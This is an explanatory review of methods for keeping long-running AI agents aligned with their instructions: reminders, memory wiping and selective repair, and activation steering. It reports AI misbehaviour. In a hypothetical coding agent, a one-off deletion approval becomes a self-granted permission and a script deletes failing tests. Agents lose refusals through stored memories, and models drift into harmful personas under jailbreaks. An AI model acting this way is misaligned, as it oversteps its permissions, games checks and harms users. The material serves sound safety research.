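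Repeating the entire rulebook was harmful. When the harness restated all the task's rules before every record, all eight runs on one machine mishandled a repeated or new code within the first 25 steps, and six also miscounted. Without the restated rules, no run made either error that early. These results suggest that a reminder should be short and specific to the next step. However, they come from one small model, and the harness always had the right count. A real harness can count finished modules, but it often can't check whether the agent is still pursuing the right goal.

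In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested reminders in SWE-agent, a coding agent. They gave it a four-part plan for fixing a software fault: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and check the patch. In one condition, the harness reinserted the plan every five steps. They ran the agent on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. They scored how closely each run followed the plan by checking which phases appeared, in what order, and whether the agent added others.

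With reminders, all four models solved more tasks, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, so better compliance can't explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped agents from exploring unrelated folders. They tried only one interval, so a reminder every ten or twenty steps might have worked as well. In other conditions, agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan, which is a reason to check a plan before the harness repeats it.

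Wu and colleagues compared giving reminders at every step with giving them only when the memory agent judged one useful. They ran the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent on τ²-bench, a 278-task successor to τ-bench.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No reminders | 55.0% |
| The memory agent's whole list, at every step | 58.6% |
| A written reminder at every step | 61.5% |
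| A written reminder only when useful | 61.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work better than constant ones, but the last two rows differ by a single task. Selective reminders did better on airline tasks and worse on retail and telecom tasks. With one attempt per task, these differences could easily be due to chance. The lower score for showing the whole list does fit Serval's finding that more repeated text isn't always better.

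Reminders helped the stronger agent less. In the main comparison, they raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 6.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 2.5. The memory agent was also Opus 4.6, so some of Sonnet's improvement may have come from getting advice from a better model. With an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent, the assisted agent's score fell slightly.

Gamage proposes choosing the interval between reminders by measuring how quickly a model stops obeying a rule. For the ban on bullet points, this means a reminder at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, just before compliance falls below 50%. That threshold is lenient, since the model may already be breaking the rule almost half the time. The intervals also apply only to the trials with the basic set of tools. When the context included descriptions of 20 more tools, Qwen obeyed the ban in only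 10% of trials at turn 5. Gamage states in the abstract that repeating the rules in time restores compliance, but none of the three experimental conditions included a repeated rule.

Failures in these trials rose with tokens, not turns, so spacing reminders by tokens would suit an agent whose steps vary in length. Gamage's interval for Mistral is about 15,000 tokens, which would mean a reminder roughly every 15 steps for the coding agent.

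There is less evidence on where to place reminders. OpenDev puts its event-triggered reminders at the end of the context, just before the model's next reply, and labels them as messages from the user. Bui reports that agents followed them noticeably more often than reminders labelled as system messages, but gives no figures. Placing a reminder at the end requires the least recomputation, because text added there leaves the cache usable. Wang and colleagues also restored their rule near the end of the context after compaction.

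### What reminders cost and where they fail

Short reminders use few tokens. Repeating the coding agent's goal and rules every 20 steps would add 32 copies over 640 steps, or about 1,900 tokens. Repeating a 2,000-token rule file at every step would add 1.28 million tokens, more than the agent's context window can hold. The harness can avoid this build-up by including each reminder in one request and then removing it. A memory agent like Wu and colleagues' costs much more to run because it adds calls to a frontier model at every step.

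Too many reminders can also distract an agent. In early versions of OpenDev, some reminders appeared after every step, and the agent got stuck in a loop of responding to them. OpenDev now limits each type of reminder. It reminds the agent about unfinished items at most twice, then accepts the agent's decision to stop. This prevents loops, but a persistent failure eventually goes uncorrected.

Long-lived agents tend to accumulate rules, most of which are irrelevant to any particular step. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns lasting rules from users' corrections to coding agents. Giving an agent only the rules relevant to its task, instead of all of them, consistently reduced violations across six settings, but the effect was small, between 1.0 and 4.8 percentage points.

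A reminder can also contradict the rest of the context, a problem that Breunig calls "context clash". As with pinning, the harness needs a reliable way to drop rules that the user has withdrawn. Corrections about a single step can cause similar trouble if they stay in the context too long. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separates guidance that should last for the whole task from advice about the latest tool result, which it applies only to the next decision.

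Reminders have the most trouble fixing failures in which the model can state the rule but breaks it anyway, which were common in Zhu and Yuan's tests. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested targeted reminders in conversations about developing ideas. A small model checked each reply and, when it found a clear violation, inserted a warning that named the broken rule. In 65% of cases, the checker's next warning named the same rule again. Even with the warnings, models still broke rules they could recall. Only one comparison showed a clear improvement, with the rate of these failures falling from 76% to 50%.

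Checking an agent's work may help more than repeating its instructions. In one of the TellOnce tests, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 54.6% of users' preferences when it received every rule and 49.8% when it received only the relevant ones. The full system, which also checked whether the agent followed the rules and had it revise the final output, reduced this to 34.7%. The results varied widely between simulated users.

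Developers can also train a model to need fewer reminders. Luo and colleagues first ran Qwen3.5-4B on 200 coding tasks with and without reminders after tool results, and it made fewer errors of all four types they counted when it had the reminders. They then trained the model, working without reminders, to imitate a copy of itself that had them. On the same kind of test, with no reminders in the context, errors fell from 446 to 222. The training also included thousands of successful coding runs, so the drop can't be attributed to the reminders alone. Such training can't cover rules specific to one job, such as the ban on touching the payments folder, so the agent still has to get those from its context.

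## When is it necessary to wipe an agent's memory?

Reminders and context resets do not remove a mistake that the agent has saved in persistent memory, so later sessions read it back. A memory wipe removes the mistake, but it also deletes everything useful. A wipe is necessary mainly when nobody can work out which entries are wrong or what the agent has built on them.

Suppose the coding agent had written a different false note. By hour three, its memory file held the command that runs the tests and a list of finished modules. The agent then asked to delete two broken files from the test folder, and the user agreed. Afterward, the agent noted that deletions in the test folder need no approval. At hour four, it added a warning that a bulk-renaming script had broken two modules. At hour five, relying on the false note, it wrote a script that deletes old test files and added a note to run this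 script before every full test.

### How a note reaches a new context

1. The agent writes a note by calling a tool. In Anthropic's version, as He explains, the model has commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete notes.
2. The harness stores the note outside the context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of up to 2,000 text files, which the agent can open like an ordinary folder.
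3. In a later session, the harness or the agent retrieves some of the notes. VS Code's local memory system, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, automatically loads the first 200 lines of the user's notes. Other harnesses tell the agent where to look, or search for entries that resemble the current task.
4. The retrieved text joins the system prompt and the user's message in the new context.

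Errors can enter when the agent writes or tidies its notes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that maintenance can change what source a memory is attributed to and how it may be used, as well as whether it is kept. In the coding example, approval for two deletions became a general permission.

After a hard reset at hour six, the new session would receive the user's rule to ask before deleting anything, followed by an exception for the test folder. The agent could reasonably assume that the user had later agreed to the exception.

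### Agents repeat what is in their memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how stored mistakes affect later tasks. They ran three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. For each task, the agent received one to four similar past tasks and what it had done in them. It had no other record of its earlier work, so it was in effect hard reset after every task. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

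| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new on the first two jobs and made almost no difference on the third. The best filter relied on correct answers, which a real harness rarely has.

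The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. An agent without memory might also give similar answers to similar questions, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. The researchers got stronger evidence by giving the driving agent the same past tasks but replacing its stored outputs with correct ones. It immediately did better, and without the strict filter the gap widened as the run continued.

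Stored experience can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software-repair tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with these strategies in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the strategies should restore the original rate. The comparison does not show whether the strategies' advice caused the drop or whether any long text about coding would have done so.

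Shao and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated customer-service job, giving it ten test requests after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This appears to be a single run, but it suggests that one memory entry can cause most of the decline in safety.

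### Ordinary notes can add up

Memory can also cause harm when no entry is false. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave AI office assistants the same test requests after different amounts of routine work. They counted a failure only if the agent behaved unsafely with its memory, behaved safely without it, and had drawn the unsafe content from memory. In two simulated offices, failure rates rose to 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old entries. The rate for a design limited to recent entries stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower.

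They also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 developer tasks. Each agent had a note about how to do the task, and following it carelessly would expose passwords or keys. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes, failures increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. The risky note was there throughout, so removing the unrelated notes might have made the agents safer. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, or only two and six tasks.

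Repeated rewriting can make accurate notes less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 first solved 19 grid puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle, and its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when each update covered all the puzzles together. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, since some of those successes may have been lucky. But average accuracy also fell over ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, from 58.5% to 38.5%.

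Agents that could revise and delete their own notes did not reliably repair this damage. The next table gives the accuracy of four newer models on these puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The first column roughly indicates how each model would score after a wipe. At step 400, a wipe would have raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek by ten points each, left GLM's unchanged and lowered Claude's by eight. Returning to the best point would have beaten a wipe for every model, although picking that point afterwards exaggerates the benefit.

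### Four ways to remove the false note

| Operation | False note | Useful notes | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | Gone | All gone | That the memory is unreliable |
| Delete selected entries | Gone, but the note about the script may remain | Kept | Which entry is wrong and what came from it |
| Return to a checkpoint from hour two | Gone, along with the note about the script | Test command and early module list kept, renaming warning lost | When the error entered |
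| Let entries expire | Stays until its time runs out | Rarely used ones go, even if they matter | How long each kind of entry stays true |

The project's files stay as they are in every case, so a new session could still find the cleanup script and run it.

**Deleting everything** also removes user preferences and lessons from failures. The new session could recover the test command from the project, but it might try the bulk-renaming script again. A wipe can also miss memories if the agent stores them in more than one place. For example, VS Code's command to clear all local memory files does not delete memories stored in the cloud.

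A wipe can also destroy the evidence of what happened. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. The user could use it to find out when the false note appeared and check every deletion after that. According to the online publication i-SCOOP, permanently deleting a memory store removes all its earlier versions, while archiving it makes it read-only and keeps it out of new sessions. Archiving the old store and starting an empty one would therefore give the agent a clean start without losing the record.

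**Selective deletion** keeps the useful notes but can leave behind whatever the agent derived from the bad one. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems after an original entry had become invalid. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries, including summaries and saved procedures, remained available to the agent. Their method withdraws everything that depends on the invalid entry, then rebuilds what it can from other sources. This reduces the share of affected entries still available to zero, but only if the system has a complete record of which entries came from which. Rebuilding is often impossible. After deletions, attempting every feasible repair restored only 24.6% of the candidates in one benchmark and 5.5% in another.

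A harness can look for bad entries by scoring the tasks that used them. In one of Xiong and colleagues' rules, the harness deletes an entry once the agent has retrieved it more than n times, if

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

where f is the number of retrievals, u is the quality score of each task that used the entry, and β is a threshold. When the scores came from correct answers, this rule raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a model gave the scores, it lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The choice of score would be a problem for the coding agent too. If the harness scored each task by whether the tests passed, the false note could do well, because deleting a failing test removes the failure.

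Users should also check that an entry has been deleted. In VS Code, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only marks it down, and users have to go to a separate settings page to delete it permanently.

**Returning to a checkpoint** removes every later entry, so no one has to trace what the bad note influenced within the memory. The amount lost depends on how long the error went unnoticed. The coding agent loses a few hours of notes, but an assistant that has served an office for months could lose most of what it has learned. Anthropic's stores save a version of each memory whenever it changes, so a user can also restore one file and leave the others alone. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question how to roll back compromised memory without destroying useful learning.

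**Expiry** requires the least attention but is badly suited to urgent errors. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and successful use can restart that period. The false note would outlast a twelve-hour job, and regular use could keep it from expiring. A single period also doesn't suit every entry, since some kinds of information go out of date much faster than others. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate rate of decay for each entry.

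Copilot also checks facts about a project against the code they cite before using them. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026), GitHub reports that it planted false memories that contradicted the code, and that agents consistently found and corrected them. But no code can show whether the user waived approval for deletions, and the agent's own cleanup script might even seem to support the false note.

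Simple expiry can still save space. Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that the agent had rarely retrieved during a set period. With the strict filter, this cut the medical-records memory from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy.

### Wiping compared with selective repair

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had led GPT-4o to a wrong answer. They marked the faulty entries for every method.

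Their own method uses a record of which memories, claims and tool results each step relied on. It finds everything that depends on the faulty entry, except steps with at least one independent source. It then deletes the entry and reruns the affected steps that the final answer needs. To test whether a repair lasted, the researchers asked the last question again in a new session with the repaired memory.

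| Method | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Useful entries kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every entry the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun every possible step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

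Multiplying the first column by the share that stayed correct gives a better measure of lasting repair. By this measure, wiping fixed about 33% of cases, selective rerunning 63%, the model judge 68% and full rerunning 78%. Selective rerunning, the cheaper method, gave the most correct answers at first but not the most repairs that lasted. It did especially badly with outdated entries, where 78.1% of the repaired answers went wrong again.

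The test probably makes wiping look worse than it would be in practice, because it wiped the agent's memory but left the failed run's intermediate claims in the context. A new context might have produced more correct answers, though the agent would still have lacked any useful memory entries it needed. Wang, Yu and colleagues also ran each method only once. In another 50 cases, most with several faulty entries, wiping recovered 6% and selective rerunning recovered 68%.

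The larger limitation is that someone had already found the faulty entries, and finding them may be the hardest part in a real run. The cases were also short sessions, and no study appears to have compared wiping with selective repair on tasks that last for hours.

### When a wipe is the better choice

A wipe makes the most sense when the harness kept no versions or sources, or when the bad entry has influenced too many others to trace. It is also reasonable when the agent does better without its memory. A developer can check this by running the same tasks with the memory on and off, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. If neither the errors nor the useful entries are easy to identify, the developer can archive the old memory, start with an empty one and copy back only the entries that someone has checked.

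The coding agent doesn't need a wipe because its memory file has only five notes. The user can read them in a minute, delete the false one and the one about the script, and keep the rest. The user also has to remove the script and restore the deleted test files from version control. If the agent has already read the false note in its current session, the harness should also clear the context.

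## How can a model be pulled back from inside?

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, whereas resets, summaries, reminders and memory repairs change the text it reads. Steering could in principle help an agent that still has its rules in the context but has stopped following them. Most of the evidence, though, concerns the character and tone of fairly small models in short conversations.

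### Building a steering vector

1. The developer collects two sets of responses to the same questions. The model shows a certain behaviour in one set and not in the other.
2. For each response, the developer records the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens.
3. The mean of the first set minus the mean of the second is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model generates new text, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer, for every token:

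h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose two flattering replies have the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two plain replies to the same questions have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (4, 3) and (1, 3), so the steering vector is their difference, (3, 0). The second number depended on the question, so it cancels out because both sets answered the same questions. If a new reply has the activation (4, 1), steering with α = −1 changes it to (1, 1), which should make the reply less flattering.

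Turner and colleagues introduced the first version of the method, activation addition, in 2023. According to Lu and colleagues, it took its direction from a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs to control traits such as flattery. Their version, contrastive activation addition, is close to the four steps above.

The effect of steering depends on the layer where it is applied and on its strength, α. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review experiments in which steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of strength with a vector for "evil". With α at 0.5, the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content.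 *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which applies steering to agents, sets the strength automatically by trying several values and keeping the largest one for which the next-token probabilities stay within a set KL divergence of the unsteered model's.

A vector may also work on some inputs and not on others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a vector's effect sometimes weakened, disappeared or reversed. This matters especially for a long-running agent, whose context may change from source code to test logs to a user's messages within an hour.

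### Persona vectors and their three uses

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person supplies only the trait's name and description. A frontier model then writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations in the two cases. The other half are used to test whether the vector works.

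Lambert describes three main uses. The first is monitoring, which uses the projection of h onto v. If v has length one, this is the dot product h·v, which measures how far h extends in the direction of v. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a harness could hold back a reply before the model starts writing it.

Persona vectors can also correct a model during generation, by subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait.

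The third use is prevention during training. Training a model on narrow data can change its whole character. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, GPT-4o answered a set of general questions safely. After researchers trained it on 6,000 samples of insecure code, it gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of the questions. To prevent this, developers add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stop adding it afterward. Because the vector already moves the activations in the direction that fits the data, training pushes the weights less in that direction. Prevention is the only one of the three uses that affects the weights, so only it could reduce a tendency that would otherwise survive every reset.

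### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector represents one trait, whereas Lu and colleagues' axis represents the assistant character as a whole. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from analyst and tutor to ghost and trickster. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judge model removed the responses in which the target model hadn't taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 responses to the same questions from each model in its ordinary assistant character.

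A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the end of this range, beyond nearly all the roles. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference of means that points in nearly the same direction:

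v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

A higher projection onto this axis means that the model is closer to its assistant character.

Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that asked them to play a character who would help with harmful requests.

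The axis captures only part of what a model is doing. Together, all the directions that separate the roles accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the text. An agent could edit a forbidden folder while sounding like a helpful assistant, and nothing in these experiments suggests that its position on the axis would reveal this.

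### How far models drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, in case one model's tendencies influenced the results.

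The target models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They moved well outside that range in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for every target model and every simulated user. Requests to write in a distinctive voice also drew the models out of character.

Drift of this kind makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In another experiment, the models first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often they complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

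*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens over longer work, using 57 real Claude Code and Codex CLI sessions. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In a session of 9,643 steps, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler.

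This is compatible with the earlier result, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked the models about themselves. Much of the drift Ding and colleagues found was mild, such as naming Python as a favourite language instead of denying any preference. The 9,643-step session came from Claude Code, so some of the other models may simply have picked up Claude's manner.

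The size of the drift depends heavily on the model and the judge. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower after real histories, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.16 lower, and GPT-6 hardly changed. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.165 lower according to the main judge, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when the researchers combined that judge's scores with a GPT model's.

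### Why a reset may not last

Lu and colleagues also tested what determines a model's position on the axis. They converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into numerical representations of their meaning, then used these to predict the position of the next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply.

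These figures make sense if the latest message largely sets the model's position anew at each turn. The change between two replies would then also depend on the previous message, which the prediction left out. Some of the high R² may reflect the topic, because a message's meaning indicates whether it comes from a coding conversation or a therapy-like one. Earlier turns also have an indirect effect by influencing what the user writes next.

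Clearing the context may correct persona drift only briefly. A companion chatbot could drift again as soon as the user repeated the emotional disclosure that caused the drift.

The right messages can also bring a model back without a reset. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranged insider trading. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned it to the assistant's range. It had given unethical information throughout the conversation, but then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

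The model's earlier replies still have some effect of their own. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim it was conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the cached keys and values for the model's past replies, shifting them towards the assistant end of the axis. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. Across 12 other questions, a score for the drifted character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

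This small, preliminary test suggests that a drifted character persists partly because the model attends to its own past replies. A hard reset removes those replies along with the cache, so it should clear this part of the drift. Any part that comes from incoming messages can return immediately.

In coding sessions, the work itself may cause drift to return. Ding and colleagues found that drift appeared early and didn't build up steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none at step 5 but had drifted by 0.68 points at step 25. Excerpts from unrelated sessions caused about as much drift as the session's own history. Across 169 compactions, the average change in drift was close to zero. A hard reset would presumably remove the drift at first, but in a model like Sonnet 4.6 the drift could return within a few dozen steps.

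### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes every token, including those for which the model is already behaving normally. Activation capping avoids this by setting a minimum, τ, for the projection onto the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has a length of one and τ is 5. If the projection is 2, then h·v − τ is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activation and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then h·v − τ is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Adding 3v to every token's activation would also have raised the first projection to 5, but it would have pushed the second from 7 to 10.

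Lu and colleagues tried many settings on Qwen and Llama and had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set τ to the 25th percentile of the projections from the responses used to build the axis. They note that this is about the average level for assistant replies. If so, the cap also slightly alters the many ordinary replies that fall below it.

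With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%. The researchers found no overall loss of ability on four tests:

- 541 problems in following instructions
- 1,400 general-knowledge questions
- 1,000 maths problems
- 171 questions on emotional intelligence

The 60% figure comes from prompts that explicitly asked the model to play a harmful character, not from conversations that drifted gradually. Without capping, 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still let roughly a quarter to a third succeed. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests they report results on, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts.

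The evidence on gradual drift comes from replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of machine consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." Given the same messages, the capped model answered with suitable caution. In another conversation, Llama had encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. The capped model identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

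These replays show that capping can change what a model says at the points where it had gone wrong. But the user's messages were written in response to the uncapped model and stayed the same in the replays. A real user might have calmed down after a more careful reply or pushed harder. There were also too few replays to show how often capping would work.

The results may not carry over to a long-running agent. The drift experiment stopped at 15 turns, and none of the conversations involved long tasks with tools. All three models were much smaller than today's frontier models and did not use extended reasoning. Even constant steering can become less effective over a conversation. In *DIAL* (2026), a score for the intended effect fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10.

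Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which companies have for their own models and anyone has for an open-weight model they run themselves. A company's ordinary API doesn't give users that access, so if the hypothetical coding agent uses a model through one, its user can only change the text, the files or the harness.

### Adjusting the steering at every turn

Capping keeps the same minimum throughout a conversation. Feng and colleagues' system instead sets new steering strengths before every reply. It has ten persona vectors, one for each end of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

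Before each reply, the model reads a description of its character and the user's latest message, then predicts how much to adjust each trait on a scale from −2 to +2. The system ignores adjustments of 0.5 or less in either direction. It multiplies each remaining trait's vector by its predicted adjustment, adds the results together and applies the combined vector while the model writes its reply.

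Feng and colleagues tested this on 800 scenarios, grouped into 100 conversations of eight. A judge model compared each model's replies with and without steering, and preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model tested. The steered replies had little or no advantage in the depth and relevance of their information, winning 48% to 61% of those comparisons. Scores on separate tests of general knowledge and truthfulness stayed about the same or rose slightly.

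However, the system was designed to adapt a character's emotions to the situation, not to hold a model to a fixed specification. In one scenario, it reduced the model's conscientiousness so that an overworked food-truck owner would sound overwhelmed when replying to an invitation to join a trade association. A high win rate on such a test is therefore not evidence that the method prevents drift. To keep an agent on specification, the system would need a fixed target and a measure of how far the agent had strayed from it. The model also predicts its own adjustments from the conversation, so a misleading conversation could lead it to choose the wrong ones.

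There may also be little room to make a well-behaved model more reliable. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding the vector for dependability raised the dependability score only from 93.5 to 93.7 out of 100. Adding the vector for carelessness at the same strength raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8.

### Tests on working agents

Ding and colleagues tried to correct the drift in their coding sessions by adding the Assistant Axis to Qwen 3 32B's activations at layer 32. They compared three steering strengths with no steering. As the strength increased, the model's projection moved back towards the assistant end, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The test covered only one layer and four settings, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed several later layers for capping. Still, it shows that a monitor could show a model back in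 its normal range when its behaviour has not improved.

A 78-token reminder did better, raising almost all the models' scores to near the maximum. But it included a statement that the models had no aesthetic preferences, which practically gave away the answers to some test questions.

Steering can also affect an agent's choice of actions. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding the difference between two tools' activations usually made a model choose the other tool. The model also filled in the arguments that the new tool required. The experiment used single-turn menus. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction that influences whether a model calls a tool. The direction also worked on new tasks, including the customer-service conversations of τ²-bench.

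The fullest test on working agents involves teams of agents that write software. Each agent has a role but sometimes does another agent's work. A code reviewer, for example, may rewrite the program when it should only comment on it. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in two existing systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT.

They built a vector for each role by comparing the model's activations on the same subtask with and without the role's instructions. They also trained a small detector to estimate, from the current activation, the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role. At each token, the system then applied

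h ← h + αpv

so that the push grew with the estimated probability. In an example from the code reviewer, the detector's estimate began to rise before the agent had written anything outside its role. This would allow the system to intervene before the mistake entered the other agents' contexts.

The table gives the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software tasks.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality score | Time per task |
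|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 s |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 s |
| Check each reply and regenerate bad ones | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 s |
| Fine-tune the model for each role | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 s |
| Steer at constant strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 s |
| Steer in proportion to p | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 s |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping, but it sometimes produced meaningless text when the agent was already keeping to its role. Scaling the steering gave slightly better software. Both methods were much faster than checking every reply afterwards, because the system didn't have to discard finished work.

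This is the best evidence that steering can keep an agent to an instruction, not just a general character. But the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they overstepped far more often than a stronger model might. ChatDev also used an average of only 24,000 to 38,000 tokens per task with and without the scaled steering, compared with the hypothetical coding agent's 640,000-token history. The role instructions stayed in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector could replace an instruction that is no longer in the context.

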